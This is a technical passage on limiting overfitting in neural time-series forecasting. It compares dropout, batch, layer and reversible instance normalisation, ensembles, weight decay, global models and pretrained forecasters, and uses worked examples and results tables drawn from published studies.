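Well-known forecasting networks mostly use low dropout rates. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which researchers at Google and Oxford introduced in 2019 for series with covariates, used a rate of 0.1 for electricity load and retail sales and 0.3 for road traffic and stock-market volatility. Volatility was the smallest of the four datasets but traffic was large, so dataset size alone does not explain the rates. Amazon's cloud version of DeepAR, a global recurrent network, uses zoneout with a default rate of 0.1.

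These settings are weak evidence that dropout helps. The search for the Temporal Fusion Transformer covered seven rates from 0.1 to 0.9 but not zero, so it could find the best of those rates but could not show that dropout was needed at all. A default setting shows only that developers found it reasonable across many uses.

Dropout helped single N-BEATS networks but harmed the average of many. For the later NBEATSx, a network for day-ahead electricity prices, an automatic search chose the dropout rate from anywhere between 0 and 1, so it could in principle switch dropout off. However, the search also chose the layer sizes, the penalties on the weights and whether to use batch normalisation, so the result would not isolate the effect of dropout. It compared 1,500 combinations on a full year of hourly prices. If a shop compared that many on 12 monthly values, the winning combination would mostly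 owe its score to chance.

### Monte Carlo dropout and forecast intervals

Someone ordering stock needs to know how far sales might differ from the forecast. Monte Carlo dropout captures only part of this uncertainty, because the spread of its forecasts over random masks leaves out the random variation in future sales, which is often the larger part.

A linear example shows how different the two can be. Suppose monthly sales vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100 and follow a first-order autoregression with r = 0.9. Even the best forecast for next month has an error with a standard deviation of 100 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 44. For sales 12 months ahead, the standard deviation of the error is 100 × √(1 − 0.9²⁴), or 96. Neither figure depends on the current level of sales.

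Now fit a linear model with two lags to unlimited data, with dropout at p = 0.5 on both inputs. For one month ahead, the weights are 0.34 and 0.25, as before. If the last two months were x₁ and x₂ above the mean, the standard deviation of the forecasts over random masks is

√(0.34²x₁² + 0.25²x₂²).

For 12 months ahead, both weights are smaller by a factor of 0.9¹¹, or 0.31, and so is the spread.

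| Last two months | Spread over masks, 1 month ahead | Real uncertainty | Spread over masks, 12 months ahead | Real uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the mean | 0 | 44 | 0 | 96 |
| Both 100 above | 42 | 44 | 13 | 96 |
| Both 200 above | 84 | 44 | 26 | 96 |

The spread over masks happens to be about right in one case, one month ahead with sales 100 above the mean. When recent sales are average, the spread is zero, which implies complete certainty. As the horizon grows, the real uncertainty more than doubles, while the spread falls by two thirds because the model relies less on its inputs and masking them changes the forecast less. A network with hidden layers would not behave exactly like this, and its spread would rarely be zero, but the masks would still contain no information about the size of future shocks.

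The usual remedy is to estimate the missing part from errors on held-back data. In 2017 Lingxue Zhu and Nikolay Laptev used this approach to forecast daily trips at Uber. They added the variance over masks to the variance of the network's errors on a separate validation set:

total variance = variance over masks + variance of held-back errors.

The second term gives the interval a sensible minimum width, and a forecaster can estimate it separately for each horizon. It already includes some of the first term, the spread across masks, because a network with badly estimated weights makes larger errors on held-back data. Adding the two can therefore make intervals too wide. The mask term is useful mainly if it is larger for the windows where the network's errors are larger, which a forecaster can check by comparing the two.

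A shop has few forecast errors with which to check its prediction intervals. The rolling-origin test described earlier gives it 36 monthly forecasts, so intervals that contain 95% of future values should miss about two. But if the true coverage were only 90% and the misses were independent, the shop would still see two or fewer misses about 29% of the time. Errors in neighbouring months are usually correlated, which makes the check even less reliable.

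## Evidence on batch normalisation in forecasting

One argument against batch normalisation in forecasting is that it erases the level of a series, which a forecast needs. An argument in its favour is that it protects a network from outliers. Most experiments compare it with layer normalisation, so they can help a forecaster choose between the two but don't show whether a network needs either.

### The level of the series

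If a shop's sales have risen from 1,000 a month to 1,300, a network that cannot tell these levels apart will make large errors. Shen, Wei and Wang (2022), in *Respecting Time Series Properties Makes Deep Time Series Forecasting Perfect*, argue that batch normalisation removes this information. Their example is a series that doubles at every step, x(t+1) = 2x(t), with a single past value as the input. One training batch contains the values 1 and 2, whose correct forecasts are 2 and 4. Another contains 4 and 8, whose correct forecasts are 8 and 16. Batch normalisation turns both batches into −1 and 1. The network therefore has to forecast both 2 and 8 from the same input, −1, which is impossible because a function gives only one output for each input.

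The arithmetic is correct. As Li Shen and colleagues point out, rescaling the whole series before training does not help, because the two batches would still have different levels. But batches of two are an extreme case, since normalisation turns any two different numbers into −1 and 1. If all four values are in one batch, they become −1.03, −0.65, 0.09 and 1.59, and the forecast 7.5 + 5.36z, where z is the normalised value, is right every time. The example also works only if every path in the network goes through the normalised layer, because a skip connection would carry the level around it.

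The bigger weakness is that the two batches look alike only in training. In use, the layer applies stored statistics, which make it a fixed linear map, so 1 and 4 give different outputs. If the network trains on the two small batches, it minimises the squared error by predicting 5 (the average of 2 and 8) for a normalised input of −1 and 10 for a normalised input of 1. Its forecast is therefore 7.5 + 2.5z, where z is the normalised input. The layer stores a mean of 3.75, the average of 1.5 and 6, and a variance of 2.125, the average of 0.25 and 4.

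| Last value | Correct forecast | z in training | Forecast in training | z in use | Forecast in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 5 | −1.89 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | −1.20 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | 5 | 0.17 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 10 | 2.92 | 14.8 |

The mean squared error is 22.5 in training but only 0.6 in use. Some damage remains, because the forecast rises by 1.7 for each unit of the last value when it should rise by 2. (Some software multiplies the batch variance by m/(m − 1) before storing it. With batches of two this lowers the slope to 1.2, but with large batches it hardly matters.)

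So the objection applies only during training, and only as much as batches differ in level. Large shuffled batches differ little, and a shop that trains on all 85 windows in a single batch avoids the conflict altogether.

Batch normalisation does not solve the separate problem of a level that drifts after training, because its stored statistics don't follow the series. Suppose the stored mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 100. If sales rise to 1,300, the layer passes on values around 3, whereas in training it mostly passed on values between −2 and 2. Later layers were trained on few such values and may respond badly. A network without batch normalisation has the same problem, since its inputs also leave the range it was trained on.

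Li Shen and colleagues recommend weight normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It writes a unit's weights as w = g × v/‖v‖, so that training adjusts their length g and their direction separately, and it uses no statistics from the data. In a one-layer network, it is equivalent to batch normalisation only if the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. They conclude from this that batch normalisation suits only strictly stationary series, whose statistical properties never change. That does not follow, because batch normalisation could still work on other series even where it differs from weight normalisation.

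They also tested on ETTh1, forecasting only the oil temperature. They trained RTNet, their own convolutional network, either directly or after a first stage that learned general features of the windows. TS2Vec also learns features first and then fits a forecast to them. The table gives the average MSE over horizons of 24 to 720 hours.

| Network | Weight normalisation | Batch normalisation | Layer normalisation | None |
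|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet, trained directly | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.106 | – |
| RTNet, features first | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.150 | – |
| TS2Vec | – | 0.137 | – | 0.116 |
| Informer | – | – | 0.186 | 0.145 |

In RTNet, the error was 20% to 24% higher with batch normalisation than with weight normalisation, but layer normalisation did worse still. Only the TS2Vec row compares batch normalisation with none, and the error there was 18% higher with it. However, the original TS2Vec forecasts with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and Li Shen and colleagues replaced this with an ordinary linear layer to add batch normalisation. Losing the penalty may explain some or all of the increase. They removed layer normalisation only from Informer's decoder, the part that produces the forecast, so the last column of the Informer row isn't a test without any normalisation. All these results also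 come from a single series.

### Outliers, and results on classification and regression

Some transformers for time series use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Zerveas, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) made this change in *A Transformer-based Framework for Multivariate Time Series Representation Learning* because they expected batch normalisation to reduce the effect of outliers, which occur in time series but not in word representations. They add that their examples vary much less in length than sentences do.

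Batch normalisation limits outliers during training. If a unit has m values in the batch, none can exceed √(m − 1) after normalisation, however large it was before. The limit is 1.7 for four values and 11 for 128. But batch normalisation in a transformer usually pools the values from all time steps, so 128 windows of 24 steps give a limit of 55, which is too high to affect most outliers. After training, there is no limit because the layer normalises with fixed statistics.

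Layer normalisation has the same kind of limit, which depends on the number of units and applies both in training and when the model is in use. An outlier in one window does not affect the other windows, but it compresses the values of the other units at its own time step. Layer normalisation might therefore handle outliers better than batch normalisation. Zerveas and colleagues did not test whether outliers explain their results.

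The comparison of the two methods covers seven datasets. The table gives accuracy for the first four, where higher is better, and RMSE for the last three.

| Dataset | Training examples | Layer normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | 204 | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Road traffic (PEMS-SF) | 267 | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| Spoken Arabic digits | 6,599 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Insect wingbeats | 30,000 | 65.8% | 68.4% |
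| Benzene concentration | 3,433 | 2.053 | 0.516 |
| Live fuel moisture | 3,493 | 42.99 | 42.61 |
| Beijing air quality (PM2.5) | 12,432 | 61.08 | 60.36 |

Batch normalisation was at least as good on every dataset. The gain on road traffic was about five times the standard deviation between runs, and the gain on benzene was far larger than that. The gain on fuel moisture was smaller than the variation between runs. Results improved on both datasets with only a few hundred examples, which may encourage forecasters with little data, although dataset size explains little here. The benzene and fuel-moisture datasets have almost the same number of examples, but batch normalisation cut the error by 75% on benzene and by 1% on fuel moisture.

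None of the seven tasks is forecasting. In each, the network takes a whole window as input and outputs either a label or a number that measures a different quantity from the values in the window. It never has to continue a series from its current level, so these results don't test the level objection.

### Eight forecasting datasets

*The Power of Architecture* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that PatchTST, the transformer that Zhong and colleagues trained on fractions of the Illness data, also uses batch normalisation. PatchTST's good results are not by themselves evidence for batch normalisation, because the model also cuts windows into segments, treats each variable as a separate series and rescales every window by its own mean and standard deviation.

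Lefei Shen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving their transformers all these features and changing only the normalisation layers. They used three architectures: an encoder-only design, in which each segment can use information from every other segment; a decoder-only design, in which it can use only earlier ones; and an encoder-decoder, which handles past and future segments in separate modules. The table gives the average MSE over four horizons, with datasets ordered by their share of anomalous windows.

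| Dataset | Anomalous windows | Encoder-only, layer | Encoder-only, batch | Encoder-decoder, layer | Encoder-decoder, batch | Decoder-only, layer | Decoder-only, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 32.2% | 1.429 | 1.278 | 1.440 | 1.333 | 1.770 | 2.124 |
| ETTh2 | 28.2% | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.359 | 0.476 | 0.441 |
| ETTm2 | 16.0% | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.336 | 0.324 |
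| Weather | 14.1% | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| ETTh1 | 12.7% | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.553 | 0.552 |
| ETTm1 | 9.9% | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.396 | 0.402 | 0.391 | 0.401 |
| Electricity | 3.4% | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| Traffic | 2.5% | 0.382 | 0.383 | 0.386 | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.384 |

On Electricity and Traffic, which have hundreds of series each, the errors of batch and layer normalisation never differ by more than 0.001. The choice matters most on Illness, the smallest dataset, where the error with batch normalisation was 11% lower than with layer normalisation in the encoder-only network but 20% higher in the decoder-only network. Both differences hold at all four forecast horizons, though these share the same few winters of test data.

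The encoder-decoder figure of 1.333 on Illness is probably a mistake. Elsewhere, the paper gives an error of 1.835 for the same network with batch normalisation. The lower figure comes from results at four horizons. Three of these are identical to results for a different architecture, and the fourth to one for the encoder-only network. If 1.835 is correct, layer normalisation did better than batch normalisation in two of the three architectures on Illness.

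Lefei Shen and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation suits series with many anomalies and layer normalisation suits stable ones. By their rule, batch normalisation should do better on the first four datasets in the table and layer normalisation on the last four. Of the 24 comparisons, 16 fit the rule, two are ties and six contradict it. With the higher encoder-decoder figure for Illness, 15 would fit and seven would not.

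This support is weaker than it may seem. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because the three architectures share the same data. The hourly and quarter-hourly ETT series also come from the same equipment, which leaves about six separate sources. Only a small gap, between 12.7% and 14.1%, separates the two groups of datasets. Lefei Shen and colleagues looked for a property that separates the groups after they had the results, and with so few datasets, other properties could separate them equally well. They describe the first four datasets as having both outliers and changing statistical properties, so their data cannot distinguish an effect of outliers from one of drift.

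The measure of anomalies is also doubtful for seasonal data. It flags values that lie above or below the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the spread of that half (the interquartile range), then counts the windows in which the share of flagged values exceeds a threshold such as 5%. In weekly flu figures, it probably flags the winter peaks, which are the main pattern a forecaster wants to predict.

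Lefei Shen and colleagues do not report how much their results varied between runs, and they used the same learning rate for both methods. Since much of the benefit of batch normalisation on images came from higher learning rates, a fair comparison would choose the rate separately for each method. With look-backs of 120 weeks, only four complete windows fit into the Illness training period without overlapping. A difference of 11% or even 20% could easily come from chance or from one unusual winter.

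### Normalising each input window

All these transformers apply another kind of normalisation before the first layer. Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which Taesung Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022, rescales each window by its own statistics and then undoes this on the forecast:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the look-back.
2. Replace each past value x with α(x − μ)/σ + β, where α and β are two numbers that training adjusts.
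3. Run the network on the rescaled window.
4. Subtract β from the output, divide by α, multiply by σ and add μ.

Suppose the shop's last 24 months have a mean of 1,300 and a standard deviation of 100. With α = 1 and β = 0, an output of 0.5 becomes a forecast of 1,350. If the mean had stayed at 1,000, the same pattern would have given the same output and a forecast of 1,050. RevIN uses only the current window's statistics and doesn't store them, so it avoids both batch noise and outdated statistics.

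The doubling series, which causes trouble for batch normalisation, is an ideal case for RevIN. With two past values as the input, RevIN normalises both (1, 2) and (16, 32) to −1 and 1. The next value in each case is five standard deviations above the window's mean. A network that has learned to output 5 therefore forecasts 1.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4 for the first window and 24 + 5 × 8 = 64 for the second. Both forecasts are correct, even if no training value exceeded 8.

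Li Shen and colleagues give a second example, which shows a weakness of both layer normalisation and RevIN. In the series 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each value from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. The windows (1, 2) and (3, 5) both normalise to (−1, 1), but their next values lie three and four standard deviations above their respective means. The network receives identical inputs, so it cannot predict both values correctly. Unlike the conflict with batch normalisation, this one remains when the trained network is used to forecast.

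Normalising a stable series can remove useful information in the same way. In the earlier example of autoregressive sales with a standard deviation of 100 and r = 0.9, the best forecast 12 months ahead has an error with a standard deviation of 96 if the forecaster knows the mean. Estimating the mean from all ten years raises this to about 100. With RevIN and a look-back of 24 months, the network has no information about whether the whole window was above or below the long-run mean, so the standard deviation of its error is at least 107, and its MSE is 16% higher than with the estimated mean. One month ahead, the increase is only about 2%, because the last value carries most of the information. If the mean has shifted, however, the ten-year average is misleading and RevIN may do much better.

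In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) tested these trade-offs by training PatchTST with different ways of rescaling the input. The test data came from later dates and from customers, solar plants or road sensors that were not in the training data. The table gives the average MSE over five runs for a look-back of 504 steps and a horizon of 168. The RevIN versions shown omit α and β.

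| Dataset | No rescaling | One mean and standard deviation for all data | RevIN | RevIN, loss on rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 60.27 | 21.33 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Solar | 2.54 | 3.24 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Traffic | 18.75 | 6.87 | 8.13 | 8.09 |

RevIN greatly reduced the error on Electricity, where customers use very different amounts. On Traffic, RevIN's error was 12% to 19% higher than with one common mean and standard deviation, across all four combinations of look-back and horizon. Berthelier and colleagues explain that the levels on Traffic vary little between sensors or over time, so RevIN has little to correct and discards information. Adding α and β made almost no difference on any dataset.

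Computing the loss before undoing the normalisation helped most on Electricity, where the customers with the highest consumption otherwise dominate the loss. A shop with one series has no such mix of large and small customers, so its gain from RevIN should be much smaller than the gain in this table. The comparison is closer to the real task for the retailer with a thousand products.

### Batch normalisation in place of RevIN

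In a test reported in *TimePre* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), batch normalisation was a poor substitute for rescaling each window. The network produces 16 possible futures for each window, and training mainly adjusts the one closest to what happened. It first rescales the window with a variant of RevIN that leaves out the largest and smallest values when computing the mean and standard deviation. If a hotel orders about 20 towels in 23 months and 400 in one, the ordinary mean is 36 and the standard deviation is 76, so the differences between normal months almost vanish after rescaling. Without the highest and lowest months, the mean is about 20.

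Jiang and colleagues replaced this layer with four standard alternatives and trained each version on electricity data. They measured error as the average distance between the actual series and the closest of the 16 forecasts.

| Normalisation of the input | Error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 12,447 | 442 |
| Instance normalisation | 9,712 | 482 |
| Layer normalisation | 9,453 | 334 |
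| Group normalisation | 8,452 | 523 |
| Instance normalisation without extreme values | 7,774 | 203 |

Batch normalisation avoided the wildly scaled forecasts that Jiang and colleagues saw with layer and group normalisation (which normalises groups of units within one example), but its average error was the highest of the five methods tested. They attribute the high error to mixing statistics across windows, which disrupts the pattern within each one. It also probably arises because batch normalisation cannot adjust to the current level of each window. The test applied normalisation to the input of a network with an unusual training method, so it is only weak evidence about batch normalisation between the hidden layers of an ordinary forecaster that already rescales its inputs.

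Rescaling each window is not always best either. Ennadir, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing*, compared several ways of scaling the inputs of transformers for classification and forecasting. No method was consistently better than the others, and in some cases leaving the data unscaled worked best. In their classification tests with a standard transformer, unscaled data gave the best or joint best accuracy on five of nine datasets. On recordings of Japanese vowels, accuracy was 98.1% without scaling, 97.8% with one mean and standard deviation for all the data, and 79.8% when each recording was scaled by its own statistics. Scaling each recording separately probably removed differences in level or spread that help to identify the class.

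Ennadir and colleagues also derived bounds on how far a transformer can separate two similar inputs under each method, and these bounds depend on the spread of the variables. If a forecaster divides sales with a standard deviation of 100 and prices with a standard deviation of 1 by the same number, the network becomes much less sensitive to prices. Scaling each variable separately avoids this. If a shop scales each variable by its mean and standard deviation over the training months, it also keeps the level of each window.

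### Tests without normalisation and on small subsets

Deciding whether to add batch normalisation to a forecasting network requires comparing the same network with and without it. Of the experiments above, only the TS2Vec test comes close to this, and its two versions differ in more than normalisation. In the study by Berthelier and colleagues, the columns without rescaling leave out only the rescaling of the input, and PatchTST still uses batch normalisation internally.

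The evidence on small data is just as indirect. Lefei Shen and colleagues trained on as little as 5% of the Weather, Electricity and Traffic data to compare types of attention, but kept the normalisation the same. Zhong and colleagues varied only dropout when they trained PatchTST on a tenth of the Illness windows. None of these experiments shows whether the benefit of batch normalisation grows or shrinks as a series gets shorter. The closest earlier result is discouraging, because batch normalisation increased overfitting in the LSTMs of Laurent and colleagues.

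A useful test would train three versions of the same forecasting model, one with batch normalisation, one with layer normalisation and one with neither, on progressively shorter histories that all end on the same date. Each version would need its own learning rate and several runs. All three should rescale the input in the same way, because otherwise batch normalisation could appear to help only by correcting badly scaled inputs, which can be fixed before training.

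## Other ways to limit overfitting, and how to choose with few test periods

Most of the experiments so far compare a network that uses dropout or batch normalisation with a similar network that does not. A forecaster can also limit overfitting by averaging several networks, penalising large weights, stopping training early, choosing a simpler model or training on more series. When one of these methods is already in use, dropout may add little, and in one well-known forecasting model it made the results worse.

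### Averaging many networks

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models. In *N-BEATS*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) trained 180 networks and took the median of their forecasts. Each network minimised one of three error measures, used one of six look-back lengths and started from different random weights. On the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, the ensemble scored 0.797 on an error scale where a seasonally adjusted naïve forecast scores 1. The competition's winner had scored 0.821, and an ensemble of only 18 networks scored 0.803.

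Oreshkin and colleagues found that dropout and penalties on squared weights improved the individual networks but hurt the ensemble. They give no figures for this and don't explain it, but the usual way of splitting up a forecast error suggests a reason. Apart from noise that no model can predict, the expected squared error has three parts. Bias is the error that remains in the average forecast over many possible training sets and random starts. Shared variance comes from accidents in the training data that mislead every network in the same way. Individual variance comes from random starts and other differences between the networks, which forecasters call diversity. Averaging M networks reduces only the last part:

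expected error = bias² + shared variance + individual variance / M.

The table uses invented numbers in which dropout adds some bias and removes mostly individual variance.

| | Bias² | Shared variance | Individual variance | One network | Average of 10 | Average of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Dropout | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Dropout cuts the error of a single network by 30% but raises the error of the large ensemble by 12%. The two versions tie at seven networks. Averaging would have removed most of the variance that dropout removes, but it can't remove the bias that dropout adds. If dropout had cut the shared variance to 1.5, it would have helped the large ensemble too, so the N-BEATS result need not hold for every network and dataset. (The formula is for a mean, while N-BEATS used a median, but the reasoning is similar.)

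In *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables*, Olivares, Challu and colleagues (2021) extended N-BEATS to electricity prices. Averaging just four networks reduced the error by about 3% compared with the best single one. They also report that batch normalisation was often harmful. In this design, each block of layers subtracts the part of the series it can fit and passes on the rest. The remainder is often close to zero, so dividing by its standard deviation is unstable.

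### Weight decay, early stopping and linear models

For a linear model with standardised inputs, the dropout penalty derived earlier equals a ridge penalty with λ = p/(1 − p). Weight decay with λ = 0.25 therefore gives the same weights as dropout with p = 0.2, without any random masks. In networks with hidden layers the two differ, and on Penn Treebank dropout did far better than the best penalty on squared weights.

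Early stopping also keeps the weights small. If training starts from zero, then after t steps at learning rate η it has covered a share 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the distance to the loss-minimising weights along any direction in which the loss has curvature h. For two standardised lags with a correlation of 0.9, the curvature is 1.9 when both weights move in the same direction and 0.1 when they move in opposite directions. With η = 0.1, 20 steps cover 99% of the distance in the first case and 18% in the second. Reaching weights such as 50 and −49 requires movement almost entirely of the second kind, so training that stops early stays far from them.

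With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.5, or dropout at p = 1/3, the model learns 17% of the second pattern, about as much as with early stopping, but only 79% of the first. With the same settings, on the autoregressive series used earlier with r = 0.9 and unlimited data, early stopping gives an MSE 14% above the best possible, and ridge or dropout gives one 32% above. Early stopping does less damage to the strong pattern in this example, but the forecaster has to choose when to stop, usually by holding back data. Olivares and colleagues held back 42 weeks of hourly prices. A shop that holds back 12 of its 120 months loses 12 of its 85 training windows and still has only one year to judge by.

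Few forecasting studies measure the effects of these methods separately. In the electric-load experiments described earlier, weight decay cut the MLP's test error by 21% and early stopping cut the convolutional network's by 14%, but weight decay made the LSTM's forecasts far worse.

A linear model with a penalty on its weights is often nearly as accurate as a neural network. On the five electricity markets that Olivares and colleagues studied, linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights had an MAE only 3% to 10% higher than that of their best network ensemble. The training data were four years of hourly prices, far more than a shop has. The network's advantage could easily disappear on a short series.

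### One network for many series

A retailer with a thousand products can reduce overfitting by training one network on all of them. Oreshkin and colleagues took this approach with a collection of tourism series and with series from M3, an older forecasting competition. The 1,045 monthly series on which local networks did so poorly in 2018 also came from M3. The table compares the N-BEATS ensemble with Theta and ARIMA, two statistical methods that forecast each series separately. The figures are average percentage errors, and the formula for M3 differs slightly from the one for Tourism.

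| Collection | Series | Mean length | Theta | ARIMA | N-BEATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 yearly | 645 | 28 | 16.90 | 17.73 | 15.93 |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 49 | 8.96 | 10.26 | 8.84 |
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 117 | 13.85 | 14.81 | 13.11 |
| Tourism yearly | 518 | 24 | 23.45 | 28.03 | 21.44 |
| Tourism quarterly | 427 | 100 | 16.15 | 16.23 | 14.78 |
| Tourism monthly | 366 | 298 | 22.11 | 21.13 | 19.29 |

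N-BEATS had the lowest error in every row, even where the average series had fewer than 30 values. Its final ensemble used neither dropout nor a penalty on the weights. Part of the gain comes from averaging many networks, so the table doesn't measure the effect of global training alone.

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. The total complexity of local models grows with the number of series, while the complexity of a global model stays constant. For example, a thousand local models with 13 weights each have 13,000 weights in total. A single global network with 5,000 weights is simpler than all of them together, although it is far more flexible than any one of them. The argument does not require the series to resemble each other.

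### Statistical methods and the length of the series

The shop with a single series can't train a global network on its own data, so its main alternative is a statistical method. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2019) tests how the ranking of the two kinds of method changes with the amount of training data. It uses 90 series of 1,000 values each. Five statistical and five machine-learning methods were trained on the first 18 values of each series and used to forecast what came next. The next value was then added to the training data, and the process was repeated to the end of the series.

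Statistical methods did better on training sets of up to about 144 values. On longer ones, machine learning did better at one-step forecasts. For forecasts of the next 18 values, the two groups ended up roughly level when the weak seasonal naïve method was excluded. Across all training lengths, ARIMA had the best average rank on the 18-value forecasts (4.77 out of ten). A penalised linear model came third (4.97), ahead of random forests (5.74).

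The shop's 120 months fall on the statistical side of that line, but the line is only a rough guide. Cerqueira and colleagues included no neural networks and used only series with at least 1,000 values. The first 120 values of a daily series cover four months, which is very different from ten years of monthly sales.

The number of seasonal cycles can matter more than the number of values. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated series of 24, 48, 96 and 200 values. They measured error by MASE, the mean absolute error divided by the average error of a naïve forecast on the training data. With 24 months of data from a process that exponential smoothing describes correctly, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for repeating last year's values. Two cycles were too few for the software to choose a seasonal model, even though the data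 were specified as monthly.

### Pretrained models used directly

Pretrained forecasting models avoid this problem, because a forecaster can give the model the shop's history and get a forecast without further training. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, is among the strongest. *t0* (2026) places it first among released models on GIFT-Eval, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists it among the top five on the fev-bench benchmark. In all eight categories that *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports for short-horizon GIFT-Eval tasks, TimesFM-3's error was 0.51 to 0.70 times that of the seasonal naïve forecast.

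It is less clear how such pretrained models compare with networks trained on the task itself. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes results on GIFT-Eval in which three pretrained models beat every statistical and neural baseline listed. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites other benchmarks where pretrained models do not beat carefully tuned networks. The pretrained models may also have been trained on some of the benchmark data.

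Ebrahim and colleagues avoided that problem by testing TimesFM-3 on their simulated series, which it can't have seen. Across 36 combinations of process and length, its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while the worst ratio for automatic ARIMA was 2.22. TimesFM-3 had its clearest advantage on very short seasonal series. With 24 months from a seasonal ARIMA process, its MASE was 1.32, against 2.28 for automatic ARIMA. But with 48 months or more, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than that of TimesFM-3. Repeating last year's values also beat TimesFM-3 on this process at every length.

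On 1,000 monthly series from M4, TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the competition's fifth to seventh entries and worse than the best four. N-BEATS beat the winner on the full set of M4 monthly series, so a global ensemble trained on the retailer's own products might beat a pretrained model. Nobody has compared the two directly here, though. TimesFM-3's licence also prohibits commercial use, so the retailer would have to choose another model.

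Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, tested older pretrained models, including Chronos-Bolt and Moirai, on 30 datasets. The best pretrained model beat four simpler methods (seasonal naïve, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a tree-based method) on 18 of them, even when the simpler methods used all the training data. On all five monthly datasets, though, one of the simpler methods had the lowest error.

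| Monthly dataset | Training months | Test forecasts | MASE, best pretrained | MASE, best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 46 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.351 |
| M3 | 49 | 1 | 2.061 | 0.602 |
| Hospital | 50 | 1 | 1.218 | 0.831 |
| Tourism | 145 | 2 | 1.364 | 1.108 |
| FRED-MD (economic data) | 436 | 5 | 0.638 | 0.594 |

The column of test forecasts, calculated from the series lengths and horizons, shows how little evidence each dataset provides. Jerome and Simon also averaged each large collection into one series, and such averages are usually smoother than the sales of a single shop. These results still make ARIMA and exponential smoothing worth trying before any network on a monthly series of ordinary length.

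### Fine-tuning, and the dropout nobody varied

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on the forecaster's own data, which brings back the risk of overfitting. Jerome and Simon mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. With all the training data, fine-tuning changed the error by more than 5% on 14 of the 30 datasets, and increased it on 11 of those. The error rose by 52% on weekly M4 data and by 51% on monthly M4 data, although the monthly figure comes from a single test forecast.

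The experiment used a dropout rate of 0.05 in the added matrices throughout, so it doesn't show whether a higher rate would have prevented the damage. *SIFT* (2026) also treats overfitting as a central problem in fine-tuning forecasters, but addresses it by training on altered copies of the data. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the whole subject largely underexplored.

Fine-tuning looks much better compared with training from scratch. In *Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning with 5% of the ETTh1 data gave an MSE of 0.375, against 0.451 for the same kind of model trained from scratch. With 20% of the data, the two were closer, at 0.357 and 0.382. The 17% reduction in error from pretraining with 5% of the data is much larger than the reduction from dropout in most of the forecasting experiments described earlier. A shop that wants to use a pretrained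 model should probably try it without fine-tuning first.

### Why two dropout rates are hard to tell apart

A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's starting weights, batch order and dropout masks. Changing the seed alters the forecast, and the difference can be as large as the effect being studied. In *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025), five seeds on ETTh1 gave an average MSE of 0.468 at a horizon of 720 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.013, or 2.8% of the average. Adaptive dropout reduced MAE by about the same percentage in its best result on shortened flu data. The effect of the seed varies between datasets, and on the Weather data the standard deviation was at most 0.001.

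Random seeds affect a comparison less when the models are very different. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) found that variation between seeds was negligible compared with differences between architectures. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) retrained five architectures with three seeds and found that the top performers stayed the same, though exact rankings varied. Changing the dropout rate within a network usually affects results much less than changing the architecture.

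The choice of test years is a bigger problem than the choice of seeds. Suppose the shop compares p = 0 with p = 0.2 over three test years, training five networks with different seeds for each rate and year. The table shows invented values for the average MAE, in units sold per month.

| Test year | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 73–84 | 52 | 47 | −5 |
| Months 85–96 | 40 | 43 | +3 |
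| Months 97–108 | 61 | 54 | −7 |
| Average | 51 | 48 | −3 |

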